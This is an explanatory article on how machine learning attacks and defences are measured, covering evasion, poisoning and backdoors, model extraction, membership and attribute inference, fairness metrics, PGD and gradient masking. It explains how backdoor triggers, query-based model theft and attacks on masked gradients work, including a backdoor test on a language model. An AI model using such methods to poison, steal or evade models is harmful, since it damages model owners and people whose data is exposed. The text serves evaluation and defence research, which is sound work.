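# How machine learning attacks and defences are evaluated together across security, privacy and fairness

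## Risks, defences and the ways they interact

A machine learning classifier is a function with adjustable parameters that takes an input, such as a photograph or a row of census data, and returns a label. During training, an algorithm adjusts the parameters to lower the loss, a number that grows as the model's predictions get worse. Developers then test the model on data it has not seen. A model can score high accuracy on this test and still misread an image that someone has altered slightly, reveal whose medical records were in its training data, or make more mistakes about women than about men. Researchers classify these failures as security, privacy and fairness problems, and have mostly studied them one at a time. A deployed model is exposed to all these risks at once, and Waheed, Duddu and Szyller (2025) note in *AMULET* that regulators in several jurisdictions are drafting rules that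 call for assessing several risks.

A risk is a way a model can fail. An attack is a procedure that causes the failure, and a defence is a change to the data, training or outputs that is meant to make it rarer. Evaluators also use attacks to measure risk, by running one and counting how often it works. A weak attack can make the risk look smaller than it is, and Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, concede that nobody can be certain a given attack has found the worst possible input. Each count also assumes a threat model, a statement of what the attacker wants, knows and can do. A "black-box" attacker sees only the model's predictions, while a "white-box" attacker also sees its parameters and internal activations.

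### Eight risks

The survey *SoK* ("systematization of knowledge"; Duddu, Szyller and Asokan, 2023) lists eight risks, and later work from the same group uses the same list.

Three of the risks concern security: evasion, poisoning and unauthorized model ownership. In evasion, the attacker alters an input while the model is in use. For example, a few pixels change in a photograph of a stop sign, too little for a person to notice, and the classifier mistakes it for a speed limit sign. In poisoning, the attacker adds malicious records to the training data so that, for example, a spam filter starts letting spam through. A backdoor is a stealthier form of poisoning in which the model behaves normally until an input carries a secret trigger, such as a yellow sticker on a road sign, and then returns the label the attacker chose. Unauthorized model ownership is theft of the model. The thief may copy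 the file or use model extraction, which involves sending queries to a paid prediction service and training a substitute model on the answers.

Four more risks concern privacy. Membership inference establishes whether a particular record was in the training data, which is damaging if that data came from, for example, patients with one disease. Attribute inference recovers a sensitive value, such as a person's race from a model's prediction of their income. Definitions differ slightly, with Duddu and colleagues assuming that the attribute is among the model's inputs and Waheed and colleagues assuming that it is absent from both the inputs and the training data. Data reconstruction recovers the training records themselves, such as a recognisable face from a face-recognition model. Some reconstruction attacks recover only the average record of a class, which is a much weaker result unless each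 class is a single person. Distribution inference reveals a property of the whole dataset, such as whether a company trained its model on data with a male-to-female ratio of 0.1 or 0.9.

The last risk is discriminatory behaviour, as when a loan model wrongly rejects applicants from one ethnic group more often than others. It can occur without an attacker, but Duddu, He and colleagues (2026), in a second survey with the short title *SoK*, assume that someone measures the disparity. This lets them treat discrimination alongside the other seven risks.

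### Defences and where they act

Defences can act at three points, which Duddu, Zhang and Asokan (2024) call pre-training, in-training and post-training in *Combining Machine Learning Defenses without Conflicts*. Pre-training defences change the data, in-training defences change the training procedure, and post-training defences change the inputs or outputs of the finished model.

Outlier removal, a defence against poisoning, usually acts on the training data. Waheed and colleagues estimate how much each training record contributes to predictions on held-out data, discard the records that contribute least and retrain the model. In watermarking, the owner adds odd inputs with chosen labels to the training data, and the model memorizes them. If a suspect model later gives the same labels for those inputs, the owner has evidence of theft. Many watermarks are in effect backdoors that the owner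 plants in their own model. Fingerprinting also provides evidence of theft, but is applied after training. It extracts a signature that the model already has, such as the position of its decision boundary, and compares it with the suspect model's.

Adversarial training works during training and targets evasion. Mądry and colleagues write it as a problem with a maximum inside a minimum:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|\le \varepsilon_{rob}} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\right]$$

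The inner part is an attack, which searches for the change δ to the input x that raises the loss L the most within a perturbation budget ε_rob. The outer part chooses parameters that keep the loss low on the altered inputs. To approximate the inner maximum, Mądry and colleagues use projected gradient descent (PGD), which starts at a random point near x, then repeatedly takes a small step that raises the loss and moves the result back within the budget if it falls outside. The model then trains on the altered input instead of the original.

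If the inner maximum were computed exactly, a loss near zero would guarantee that no attack within the budget succeeds. PGD may not find the exact maximum, because a network's loss has many separate peaks. Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD 100,000 times on individual images and kept finding peaks of similar height. This is good evidence that other gradient-based attacks are unlikely to do better, but the researchers leave the general claim as a conjecture. Their best model for CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs, still classified only 46% of images correctly under their strongest attacks.

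Differential privacy limits what a model can reveal about any one training record. Abadi, McMahan and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy*, use the following definition. A randomised procedure M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two datasets d and d′ that differ by one record, and any set S of possible outputs,

$$\Pr[M(d)\in S] \le e^{\varepsilon_{dp}}\,\Pr[M(d')\in S]+\delta$$

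The privacy budget ε_dp is unrelated to ε_rob, and δ here is a small probability, not the perturbation above. If δ is zero, adding or removing one person's record can make any outcome at most about 2.7 times as likely when ε_dp = 1, and nearly 3,000 times as likely when ε_dp = 8. A nonzero δ allows for rare failures of this bound, and Abadi and colleagues prefer it to be smaller than one divided by the number of records.

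To meet the definition, they use differentially private stochastic gradient descent (DP-SGD). Each step draws a random group of records and computes a separate gradient for each record, which is the direction in which that record would push the parameters. It then shrinks any gradient longer than a threshold C to length C, which is called clipping and limits how much one record can contribute. Finally, it adds up the gradients, adds random noise in proportion to C to hide each record's remaining contribution, and moves the parameters by the noisy average.

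A procedure called an "accountant" totals the privacy loss over all steps, and the choice of accountant can change the total considerably. For one run of 10,000 steps, each on about 1% of the data, Abadi and colleagues' method gives ε_dp ≈ 1.26, while the older theorem gives 9.34 for the same training. So a published ε_dp is an upper bound on leakage and a poor guide to how much an actual attacker would learn. *Beyond Membership* (2025) adds that the bound holds only for a chosen definition of neighbouring datasets, and that accountants do not always give tight bounds. The survey *Differential Privacy in Machine Learning* (2025) reports that the performance of DP-SGD depends heavily on the clipping threshold, noise level, learning rate and batch size.

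For discrimination, developers can impose group fairness, a requirement that the model treat demographic groups alike by some statistical measure. Deleting the sensitive attribute from the data is not enough, since other attributes correlate with it. Zhang, Lemoine and Mitchell (2018), in *Mitigating Unwanted Biases with Adversarial Learning*, instead train two networks together. A predictor learns the task, and an "adversary", which despite its name is a tool of the developer, learns to guess the sensitive attribute from the predictor's output. If L_P and L_A are the losses of predictor and adversary, the predictor adjusts its parameters W by moving against

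$$\nabla_W L_P \;-\; \mathrm{proj}_{\nabla_W L_A}\nabla_W L_P \;-\; \alpha\,\nabla_W L_A$$

The first term improves the predictions. The second removes any part of that improvement that would help the adversary, and the third increases the adversary's error, with α controlling the strength of this effect. The type of fairness depends on the adversary's inputs. If the adversary receives only the prediction, the method targets demographic parity, where predictions are independent of group. If it also receives the true label, the method targets equality of odds, where predictions are independent of group among people with the same true label. On a census dataset, Zhang and colleagues came within 1% of equality of odds when predicting income brackets, with little loss of accuracy.

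Explanations also come under fairness, although they reveal discrimination and don't reduce it by themselves. A loan rejection, for example, can be explained without retraining the model by scoring how much each attribute influenced the decision, listing the training records most responsible for it, or finding the smallest change to the application that would have secured approval.

### Overfitting and memorization

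Why would a defence against one risk affect another? Duddu and colleagues conjecture in their 2023 survey that the usual causes are overfitting and memorization. They measure overfitting as generalization error, the gap between the average loss ℓ of the model f_θ on test data and on training data:

$$G_{err}=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D_{te}}[\ell(f_\theta(x),y)]-\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D_{tr}}[\ell(f_\theta(x),y)]$$

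In practice the gap is measured using accuracy instead of loss, so a model that is right on 99% of training records and 80% of test records has a gap of 19 percentage points.

Memorization concerns a single record. Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, defines it for a training algorithm A, a dataset S and the record (x_i, y_i):

$$\mathrm{mem}(A,S,i)=\Pr_{h\sim A(S)}[h(x_i)=y_i]-\Pr_{h\sim A(S\setminus i)}[h(x_i)=y_i]$$

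The first probability is the chance that a model h trained on all of S labels the record correctly, and the second is the same chance when the record is left out of training. If 95 of 100 models trained with a photograph of an owl label it correctly, and only 10 of 100 trained without it do, the score is 0.85. Feldman counts a label as memorized when the score exceeds a fixed constant such as 0.5.

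Feldman argues that accurate learning often requires memorization. Many datasets have a long tail of rare cases, some of which appear only once. A learning algorithm cannot distinguish a lone example that is a fluke from one whose kind will appear again in the test data, so the best policy is to memorize both. In his numerical example, with 50,000 records and 50,000 kinds of case, about 17% of records are the only one of their kind, and failing to fit them adds about 7 percentage points to the learner's error. DP-SGD reduces accuracy partly because limiting the influence of every record also limits memorization. Feldman cites a private model that scored 82.7% on a dataset of house numbers, where its non-private counterpart scored 92.8%.

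*Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), a survey, cautions that it is unclear how far such theoretical models describe typical datasets. Some direct evidence comes from *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why* (Feldman and Zhang, 2020). Applying Feldman's formula literally to 50,000 records would require millions of training runs, so Feldman and Zhang instead trained thousands of models on random 70% subsets and compared, for each record, the models trained on it with those that were not. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, about 32% of records scored 0.3 or more on this comparison. Removing those records lowered test accuracy by about 3.4 points, compared with 2.6 for a random set of the same size. This result is consistent with the theory but does not settle whether it is correct.

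Feldman also shows that the average memorization score equals the generalization gap in accuracy, in expectation over the choice of dataset. This equality assumes that training and test data come from the same source. Duddu and colleagues construct small artificial datasets where a model overfits without memorizing, or memorizes without overfitting, but this is compatible with Feldman's result because they add noise to only the training data or only the test data. Measuring both overfitting and memorization is also worthwhile because a model with a small average gap can still have memorized a handful of unusual people, who are then the easiest targets for membership inference.

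### Three kinds of interaction

Aalto University's *Deployment Concerns for ML Systems* (2026) separates three questions: how a defence affects risks it was not built for, how defences affect each other, and how attacks help each other. It calls all three "unintended interactions". Duddu and colleagues (2023) used the term only for a defence's effect on an unrelated risk, and this narrower use avoids much confusion. An intended interaction is then a defence's effect on the risk it was built to reduce.

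A table with defences as rows and risks as columns makes the first question concrete. The dots mark the intended interactions.

| Defence | Evasion | Poisoning | Model ownership | Membership inference | Attribute inference | Data reconstruction | Distribution inference | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | ● | | | | | | | |
| Outlier removal | | ● | | | | | | |
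| Watermarking | | | ● | | | | | |
| Fingerprinting | | | ● | | | | | |
| DP-SGD | | | | ● | | ● | | |
| Group fairness | | | | | | | | ● |
| Explanations | | | | | | | | ● |

Ordinary evaluation fills one cell per row, or two for DP-SGD, and leaves the other 48 blank. Some of those blanks matter. Adversarial training, for example, can make membership inference easier. When Duddu and colleagues searched the literature for their 2023 survey, they found no study for 14 cells. They filled the four cells for watermarking and privacy by analogy with poisoning, because nobody had tested those combinations directly.

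The columns for attribute inference and distribution inference have no dot. Formal definitions of attribute privacy and distribution privacy exist for database queries, but adapting them to machine learning remains an open problem. Waheed and colleagues credit DP-SGD with some protection against attribute inference, but their software library includes no defence for either risk. For now, most of a model's protection against these risks is likely to be a side effect of something else.

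The table doesn't show whether two defences still work when used together, which a developer who applies both needs to know. Duddu, Zhang and Asokan call it a conflict when one defence makes another ineffective, and alignment when the two are compatible or one helps the other. For example, watermarking and adversarial training can conflict because the owner watermarks a model by adding unusual records for it to memorize, and adversarial training then suppresses their influence.

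Attackers can also help each other, which Duddu, He and colleagues call collusion. Someone searching for an input that fools a model may send it many queries and discard every answer except the last. A model thief could use the discarded answers to train a copy, so the two attackers have reason to share the cost of the queries, or one can sell the answers to the other.

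## How each risk is turned into a number

An evaluator fills each cell in a table of defences and risks by attacking one model with the defence and one without it, then comparing the results. Each risk has its own metrics, and the choice of metric can determine whether a defence seems to help or harm.

### Accuracy under attack

Waheed and colleagues, whose library Amulet covers all eight risks, build several of its metrics from ordinary accuracy. For a model f and a set D of labelled inputs,

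$$\mathrm{Acc}(D)=\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(x,y)\in D}\mathbb{1}[f(x)=y]$$

where the bracket counts as 1 if the prediction matches the label and 0 if it doesn't. On unaltered test data the formula gives clean accuracy, the usual measure of a model's utility. On inputs that an evasion attack has altered, it gives robust accuracy.

A robust accuracy figure means little without the perturbation budget. Waheed and colleagues' undefended census model had a robust accuracy of 74% at a budget of 0.01 and 21% at 0.1. The figure also depends on the attack used. A weak attack understates the risk, so measured robust accuracy is an upper limit on the true value.

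Other evaluators report the attack success rate, the share of attacked inputs on which the attacker gets the intended result. This rate depends on which inputs and which errors are counted. Suppose a model classifies 900 of 1,000 images correctly, and only 450 of those after an attack. Robust accuracy is 45%. The attack success rate is 55% if every wrong answer counts, but 50% if the evaluator leaves out the 100 images that the model got wrong before the attack. If only one particular wrong label counts as success, the rate may be much lower.

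For backdoors, the attack success rate is the share of inputs carrying the trigger that the model assigns to the attacker's chosen class. The rate is rarely zero even for a clean model, which puts some inputs in that class by mistake. On a dataset of celebrity photographs, Waheed and colleagues measured about 8% for a clean model and 96% for a backdoored one. In a test on a language model, the rate was still 7 to 8% after a filter removed the trigger from every input, so the remaining cases were ordinary errors. Evaluations should also report clean accuracy, since a backdoor that ruins the model's normal behaviour would soon be noticed.

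### Fidelity and correct fidelity

Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues (2019), in *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks*, separate two things that a model thief may want. A thief who wants to avoid paying for a service needs a copy that gives right answers. A thief who plans further attacks needs a copy that gives the same answers as the victim, because inputs that fool a close copy are more likely to fool the original. The two aims conflict wherever the victim is wrong. Fidelity measures agreement between a victim f and a stolen model g:

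$$\mathrm{Fid}=\Pr_{x\sim D_F}[\,g(x)=f(x)\,]$$

Fidelity depends on the input distribution D_F. Two models can agree on ordinary photographs but disagree on the altered ones that matter to someone preparing an evasion attack. Only a functionally equivalent copy, one that matches the victim on every possible input, scores 100% on all distributions. Jagielski and colleagues prove that checking two networks for such equivalence is NP-hard in general, even with access to both sets of parameters, so in practice evaluators estimate fidelity from a sample of inputs.

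Fidelity can also be high without any theft. If two people independently train two-class models that are each 90% accurate and make unrelated errors, the models agree on 82% of inputs (0.9² + 0.1²). *Beyond Slow Signs in High-fidelity Model Extraction* (2024) cites a study where the attacker had all of the victim's training data and hyperparameters (the settings of the training procedure), and the best copy still reached only 93.4% fidelity. Both the fidelity expected without theft and the highest achievable fidelity vary with the task, and a fidelity of 94% is less impressive with two classes than with a hundred.

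High fidelity to a poor model is a poor prize, which is the reason for a further metric called correct fidelity. It comes in two forms. The joint form is the share of all inputs on which both models agree and are right. The conditional form is the share of agreements that are right, which equals the joint form divided by fidelity:

$$\mathrm{Fid}_{joint}=\Pr[g(x)=f(x)=y],\qquad \mathrm{Fid}_{cond}=\frac{\Pr[g(x)=f(x)=y]}{\Pr[g(x)=f(x)]}$$

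Suppose a copy agrees with the victim model on 900 of 1,000 inputs, and both are right on 760 of those 900. Fidelity is 90% (900 of 1,000), joint correct fidelity is 76% (760 of 1,000), and conditional correct fidelity is 84.4% (760 of 900). An evaluator who mixed up the joint and conditional forms could mistake the eight-point difference for the effect of a defence.

The mix-up is a real danger. Waheed and colleagues define only the conditional form, but some of their figures fit the joint one. This is easy to check on a two-class task, because exactly one model is right whenever the two disagree. If A_f and A_g are the accuracies of victim and copy, it follows that

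$$\mathrm{Fid}_{joint}=\tfrac{1}{2}\,(A_f+A_g+\mathrm{Fid}-1)$$

For one adversarially trained census model, the two accuracies are 82.27% and 82.74%, and fidelity is 95.30%. These give a correct fidelity of 80.2% in the joint form and 84.1% in the conditional form. The published figure is 84.10%, which matches the conditional form. For a census model in the outlier-removal experiment, the joint form gives 84.14% and the conditional form gives 84.9%. The published figure is 84.14%, which matches the joint form. On two-class tasks, correct fidelity can be calculated from the two accuracies and fidelity, so it adds no information to them.

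When fidelity is nearly perfect, both forms of correct fidelity nearly equal the victim's accuracy. If the copy agrees with the 80%-accurate victim on 998 of 1,000 inputs, and 799 of those answers are right, the joint form is 79.9% and the conditional form is 80.1%. While fidelity stays this high, a fall in correct fidelity can only mean that the victim has become less accurate. On one set of face photographs, Waheed and colleagues report 99.7% fidelity and 66.0% correct fidelity for a victim whose accuracy was also 66.0%.

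Fidelity measures model theft by how closely the stolen model's predictions match the original's. Watermarks and fingerprints, which detect theft afterwards, need two error rates: how often the test misses a stolen model, and how often it flags an independently trained model as stolen.

### Membership inference and confident guesses

An attacker who guesses whether records were in the training data can make two kinds of error. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of members the attacker correctly calls members, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of non-members the attacker wrongly calls members. Balanced accuracy averages the success rates on the two groups:

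$$\mathrm{Acc}_{bal}=\tfrac{1}{2}\,\big(\mathrm{TPR}+(1-\mathrm{FPR})\big)$$

Random guessing scores 50%. The survey *Membership Inference Attacks on Recommender System* (2025) also lists "membership advantage", the true positive rate minus the false positive rate, which gives the same information on a scale where guessing scores 0.

Most attacks produce a confidence score for each record, and the attacker chooses how high the score must be before calling the record a member. Lowering this threshold catches more members and accuses more non-members. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots TPR against FPR for every threshold, and the area under it, ROC AUC, summarises the curve:

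$$\mathrm{AUC}=\int_0^1 \mathrm{TPR}\; d(\mathrm{FPR})$$

The AUC is the probability that a random member gets a higher score than a random non-member, counting ties as half. An AUC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

Balanced accuracy and AUC can both miss a serious leak. Suppose there are 10,000 members and 10,000 non-members, and an attacker identifies 100 of the members with certainty and guesses at random for everyone else. The attacker is right about 5,050 members (the 100, plus half of the other 9,900) and 5,000 non-members. Balanced accuracy is therefore 50.25% and the AUC is 0.505, so the model looks safe by either measure even though 100 people have lost their privacy.

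The attacker now ranks everyone by confidence and accuses them in that order until 10 non-members have been wrongly accused, an FPR of 0.1%. The 100 certain cases come first. Everyone else follows in random order, so about 10 more members are accused along with the 10 non-members. The TPR at 0.1% FPR is therefore about 110 out of 10,000, or 1.1%, eleven times the 0.1% expected by chance. A second attacker who is right about each person with probability 50.25% has the same balanced accuracy, but finds only about 10 members for the same 10 false accusations.

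*Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini, Chien and colleagues, 2021) uses a similar comparison to argue that evaluators should report TPR at a fixed low FPR, such as 0.1% or 0.001%, preferably with the whole ROC curve on a logarithmic scale. Its real example is a simple attack that calls a record a member if the model's loss on it is low. Against a CIFAR-10 classifier with 92% test accuracy, this attack has a balanced accuracy of 60%. But among the 1% of images with the lowest loss, which the attack rates most likely to be members, it is right only 48% of the time. At an FPR of 0.1%, it finds no members. Its balanced accuracy comes from recognising non-members, since it is always right about the 1% of images with the highest loss. AUC has a similar fault, because more than half of it can come from false positive rates above 50%, which no attacker could use.

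The low-FPR metric suits an attacker or auditor for whom a false accusation is a serious error. *A Full-Pipeline Framework for Evaluating Membership Inference Attacks in Machine Learning* (2026) recommends the true negative rate at a low false negative rate for screening tasks such as copyright enforcement, where missing a member is worse than checking a few extra records. It recommends balanced accuracy when both errors are about equally serious.

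Even at a low FPR, an accusation may be unreliable. Carlini and colleagues prefer TPR and FPR partly because neither depends on how common members are in the population. But an attacker who wants to know whether to believe a positive result does need that share, π:

$$\mathrm{precision}=\frac{\pi\,\mathrm{TPR}}{\pi\,\mathrm{TPR}+(1-\pi)\,\mathrm{FPR}}$$

With the TPR of 1.1% and FPR of 0.1% from the example, 92% of accusations are correct if half the population are members. This falls to 55% if 10% are members, and to 10% if 1% are. *A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference* (2026) recalculated published results for a population with 10% members, and found that 16 of 61 combinations of attack and dataset kept a precision of at least 95%. Some of the others were counted as falling short only because their publications lacked the figures needed to check.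 One attack reached 100% precision by identifying a single member.

Jebreel, Khalil and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions*, add that evaluators usually choose the threshold using the target model's own membership labels, which a real attacker wouldn't have. When Jebreel and colleagues set the threshold for LiRA, Carlini and colleagues' attack, using only models that the attacker could train, the actual false-positive rate (FPR) differed from the intended one, and precision often fell substantially for populations with few members. The records that LiRA flagged at very low FPRs also changed a lot from one training run to the next, although its ranking of records was steadier. These results are good reasons to doubt that an outsider could confidently claim that a named person's record was in the training data, but they matter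 less to a developer who has the labels and wants to know the worst case.

A more basic problem with the low-FPR metric is that it still averages over everyone in the data. Aerni, Zhang and Tramèr (2024), in *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading*, show this with a deliberately absurd defence called "name and shame". It publishes whether one particular person was in the training data, leaving that person with no privacy, and protects everyone else perfectly. With 10,000 members, this adds only about 0.01 percentage points to the TPR, and the defence looks even better as more people are added to the dataset.

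Aerni and colleagues instead insert "canaries", records that imitate the most vulnerable members, and measure the TPR at a low FPR on the canaries alone. They tested five published defences, using canaries and attacks adapted to each, and found about ten times as much leakage as the standard evaluation had shown. This does not measure how many people are at risk, so it can supplement the population figure but not replace it.

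### Attributes, distributions and reconstructed records

Evaluations of attribute inference also use balanced accuracy and AUC. Ordinary accuracy would be misleading because if 85% of people in a dataset belong to one racial group, an attacker who always guesses that group is 85% accurate without learning anything. This attacker's balanced accuracy is only 50%. A score above 50% is still ambiguous. Income and sex are correlated in the population, so a perfectly accurate income prediction would reveal something about sex even if the model had not memorized anyone's data.

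Waheed and colleagues report attack accuracy for distribution inference. In each trial, the attacker targets a whole model and guesses which of several distributions its training data came from. With two candidates, random guessing is 50% accurate. Accuracy depends heavily on which candidates the evaluator picks, because telling a male-to-female ratio of 0.1 from one of 0.9 is far easier than telling 0.5 from 0.6.

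Data reconstruction calls for a measure of resemblance. Amulet's attack produces one record for each class, and the library compares it with the average training record of that class by mean squared error (MSE). For C classes, with reconstruction x̂_c and class average x̄_c,

$$\mathrm{MSE}=\frac{1}{C}\sum_{c=1}^{C}\lVert \hat{x}_c-\bar{x}_c\rVert_2^2$$

A lower MSE means a closer reconstruction and so a worse leak. The MSE also depends on the number of classes. Earlier researchers got about 0.1 with eight classes, while Waheed and colleagues got about 0.2 on a two-class version of the celebrity photographs, and they attribute the difference to records varying less within smaller classes.

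MSE compares images pixel by pixel and ignores the pattern that the pixels form. The structural similarity index (SSIM) tries to correct this. For a target image u and a reconstruction v, with means μ, variances σ² and covariance σ_uv, it multiplies two fractions:

$$\mathrm{SSIM}(u,v)=\frac{2\mu_u\mu_v+c_1}{\mu_u^2+\mu_v^2+c_1}\cdot\frac{2\sigma_{uv}+c_2}{\sigma_u^2+\sigma_v^2+c_2}$$

The first fraction compares overall brightness, and the second compares contrast and pattern. The small constants c₁ and c₂ prevent division by zero, and identical images score 1. For example, suppose half of an image's pixels have brightness 0.4 and half have 0.6. One reconstruction is uniform grey at 0.5, and another has the right pattern but is 0.1 too bright everywhere. Both have a squared error of 0.01 per pixel, but with the usual constants the grey image has an SSIM of about 0.08 and the brighter one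 about 0.98.

But neither metric can show whether anyone's privacy has suffered, because a perfect match to a class average may expose nobody, and a blurred picture of one patient may still let a colleague recognise them.

### Gaps and ratios between groups

Fairness metrics compare a model's decisions for two groups, labelled a = 0 and a = 1. The demographic parity gap is the difference in how often each group gets the favourable decision, f(x) = 1:

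$$\mathrm{DP}=\big|\Pr(f(x)=1\mid a=0)-\Pr(f(x)=1\mid a=1)\big|$$

The p%-rule uses the same two rates but divides the smaller by the larger. A lender that approves 50% of one group and 40% of the other has a gap of 10 percentage points and a p of 80%. If it becomes stricter and approves only 10% and 5%, it looks fairer by the gap, which shrinks to 5 points, but less fair by the p%-rule, because p drops to 50%.

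Equalized odds, also called equality of odds, compares the groups' true positive rates and false positive rates. For loans, these are the approval rates among people who would repay and among people who would default. Waheed and colleagues add the two gaps together, while other evaluators take the larger one. If the gaps are 6 and 4 points, adding them gives 10 and taking the larger gives 6.

An accurate model can't fully satisfy both demographic parity and equalized odds if the groups differ in their true outcomes. Suppose 50% of one group would repay a loan and 30% of the other. A lender with perfect foresight approves exactly those people. Its equalized odds gap is zero, its demographic parity gap is 20 points, and p, the ratio of its approval rates, is 60%. Whether this lender is fair depends partly on why the groups differ, and no metric computed from predictions and labels can show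 that.

These numbers are also noisy for small groups. If the test data has only 50 minority borrowers who would repay, one changed decision moves that group's true positive rate by 2 percentage points.

### Utility, and the case for a single score

An evaluation must measure utility alongside every risk, because a defence can improve most risk metrics just by making the model worse. For example, a model that approves every loan application is useless, but no altered input can change its answer, its output reveals nothing about who was in the training data, and both fairness gaps are zero.

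Unequal utility also distorts comparisons between defences. Aerni and colleagues studied five defences whose original evaluations reported a better privacy-utility trade-off than DP-SGD, but none of those evaluations included a DP-SGD model with more than 80% accuracy on CIFAR-10. Aerni and colleagues tuned DP-SGD to at least 88% accuracy, in line with the other defences, by adding so little noise that the formal privacy guarantee became meaningless. The tuned model still leaked less than any of the five defences in their tests.

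Could an evaluator combine everything into one trustworthiness score? The metrics have no common scale. They differ in direction, and also in the value they take when an attack achieves nothing or a model treats groups alike:

| Risk | Metric | Value with no attack success or disparity | A higher value is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evasion | Robust accuracy | Clean accuracy | Better |
| Poisoning (backdoor) | Attack success rate | Rate for a clean model | Worse |
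| Model ownership | Fidelity | Agreement with an independent model | Worse |
| Membership inference | TPR at 0.1% FPR | 0.1% | Worse |
| Attribute inference | Balanced accuracy | 50% | Worse |
| Distribution inference | Attack accuracy | 50% with two candidates | Worse |
| Data reconstruction | MSE | Error of a guess made without the model | Better |
| Discrimination | Equalized odds gap | 0 | Worse |

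Any score therefore needs a rule for converting the metrics, and the choice of rule can decide which model ranks first. Suppose model A has a robust accuracy of 50% and a membership TPR of 1.1% at 0.1% FPR, while model B has 45% and 0.1%. Averaging robust accuracy with 100% minus the TPR puts A ahead by two points, even though A leaks at eleven times the rate of chance and B doesn't leak at all by this measure. A common alternative rescales each metric so that the best model gets 1 and the worst gets 0, which ties A and B at 0.5. Adding a third model can then break the tie in either direction, even though A's and B's own metrics stay the same. If the third model has 48% robust accuracy and a 20% TPR, A's average rises to 0.97 and B's stays at 0.5. If it has 10% and 0.5% instead, B's average rises to 0.94 and A's stays at 0.5.

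Combining the risks into one score can still be useful, because a developer can release only one version of a model and has to weigh the risks against each other to choose it. Writing the weights down lets others criticise them, which they can't do with a private judgement. A list of eight separate risks often doesn't produce a ranking, because each candidate does better than the others on at least one. Within one deployment, the risks may also be measurable in a common unit. A hospital, for example, could estimate the harm from a misread scan and from an exposed patient record, then compare models by expected harm.

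Those estimates don't carry over to a bank or a social network, so a general-purpose score has no such unit. Such a score also lets strength in one area offset failure in another, so a small gain in robustness can hide a serious leak of medical records. Even for membership inference alone, the survey of attacks on recommender systems concludes that no single metric captures the risk, and recommends reporting AUC and low-FPR results together with the threshold and the share of members.

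Averaging is especially unhelpful for studying side effects. If a defence improves one risk and worsens another by the same amount, the average does not change, so an evaluator would miss the side effect they are looking for. Waheed and colleagues report each metric separately. A developer who needs a ranking can first reject any model that fails a minimum standard on some risk, then score the rest using weights chosen for the intended use.

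## How security benchmarks compare defences

Robust accuracy gives a fair comparison of two defences only if the attack is about equally good at finding the weaknesses of both. Researchers have tried to meet this condition by running the same attacks on every defence or by designing a new attack for each one. The two approaches sometimes lead to different conclusions about which defences work.

### Projected gradient descent as a measuring instrument

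Most evaluations of evasion start from PGD. Unlike in adversarial training, the parameters θ stay fixed, and the evaluator runs PGD on test images to measure robust accuracy. The most common budget lets every pixel value change by at most ε_rob, and each step of the attack is then

$$x^{t+1}=\Pi_{\varepsilon_{rob}}\Big(x^{t}+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_{x}L(\theta,x^{t},y)\big)\Big)$$

The gradient ∇_x L shows, for each pixel value, whether a small increase would raise or lower the loss. The sign function keeps only that direction, so every value moves by the same step size α. If a value has left the budget, the projection Π then moves it back to the budget's edge.

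Suppose a pixel has a value of 100 on a scale from 0 to 255, and the attack has a budget of 8 and a step size of 2. The attack starts at a random value between 92 and 108, say 97. If brightening the pixel keeps raising the loss, the value goes to 99, 101, 103, 105 and 107. The next step would take it to 109, so the projection sets it to 108. The attack updates all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image this way at once and computes a new gradient after each step. If the model still classifies the image correctly at the end, the evaluator can restart from another random point, and the image counts as robust only if every attempt fails.

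Measured robust accuracy is only an upper bound, because a failed attack doesn't prove that an image is safe. Write δ_i for the change that the attack finds for image x_i. Then

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbb{1}\big[f(x_i+\delta)=y_i\ \text{for all}\ \|\delta\|\le\varepsilon_{rob}\big]\;\le\;\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbb{1}\big[f(x_i+\delta_i)=y_i\big]$$

True robust accuracy is the share of images that the model gets right under every permitted change. The model also gets each of those images right under the attack, so the accuracy measured under attack is never lower than the true robust accuracy. Poor attack settings raise the measured accuracy. For example, ten steps of 0.5 from the original image move a pixel value by at most 5, so they never reach the edge of a budget of 8.

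A model's robust accuracy is the share of images it labels correctly under every permitted change. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) notes that computing this exactly is NP-hard even for single-layer networks. Attacks give an upper bound. Some defences also allow a proof that no permitted change can alter a particular image's label, which gives a lower bound, but this bound is often far too low for models not trained with such proofs in mind. The two bounds can still be close. For one model on RobustBench's CIFAR-10 leaderboard, a public ranking of robust image classifiers, proofs cover 32.24% of images and attacks fail on 32.64%, so the true figure lies between the two. However, this model labels only 44.73% of unaltered images correctly.

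### Gradient masking

PGD needs a useful gradient, and a defence can remove it without making the model more robust. For example, a defence might round every pixel value to the nearest multiple of 16 before the model classifies the image. A tiny change to a pixel almost never changes the rounded value, so the gradient is zero and PGD stays where it started. The model looks robust, but images that fool it still exist within the budget. Researchers call this gradient masking, or obfuscated gradients.

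In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences from papers accepted that year at a leading machine learning conference, whose designers claimed without proof that they withstood white-box attackers. Seven relied on masked gradients, and the researchers broke six of these completely and one partly. To attack defences that used operations such as rounding, they ran the defence unchanged to get the prediction but used a smooth approximation to compute the gradient. To attack defences that added randomness, they averaged the gradient over many random draws. Mądry and colleagues' adversarial training was among the nine and did not rely on masking.

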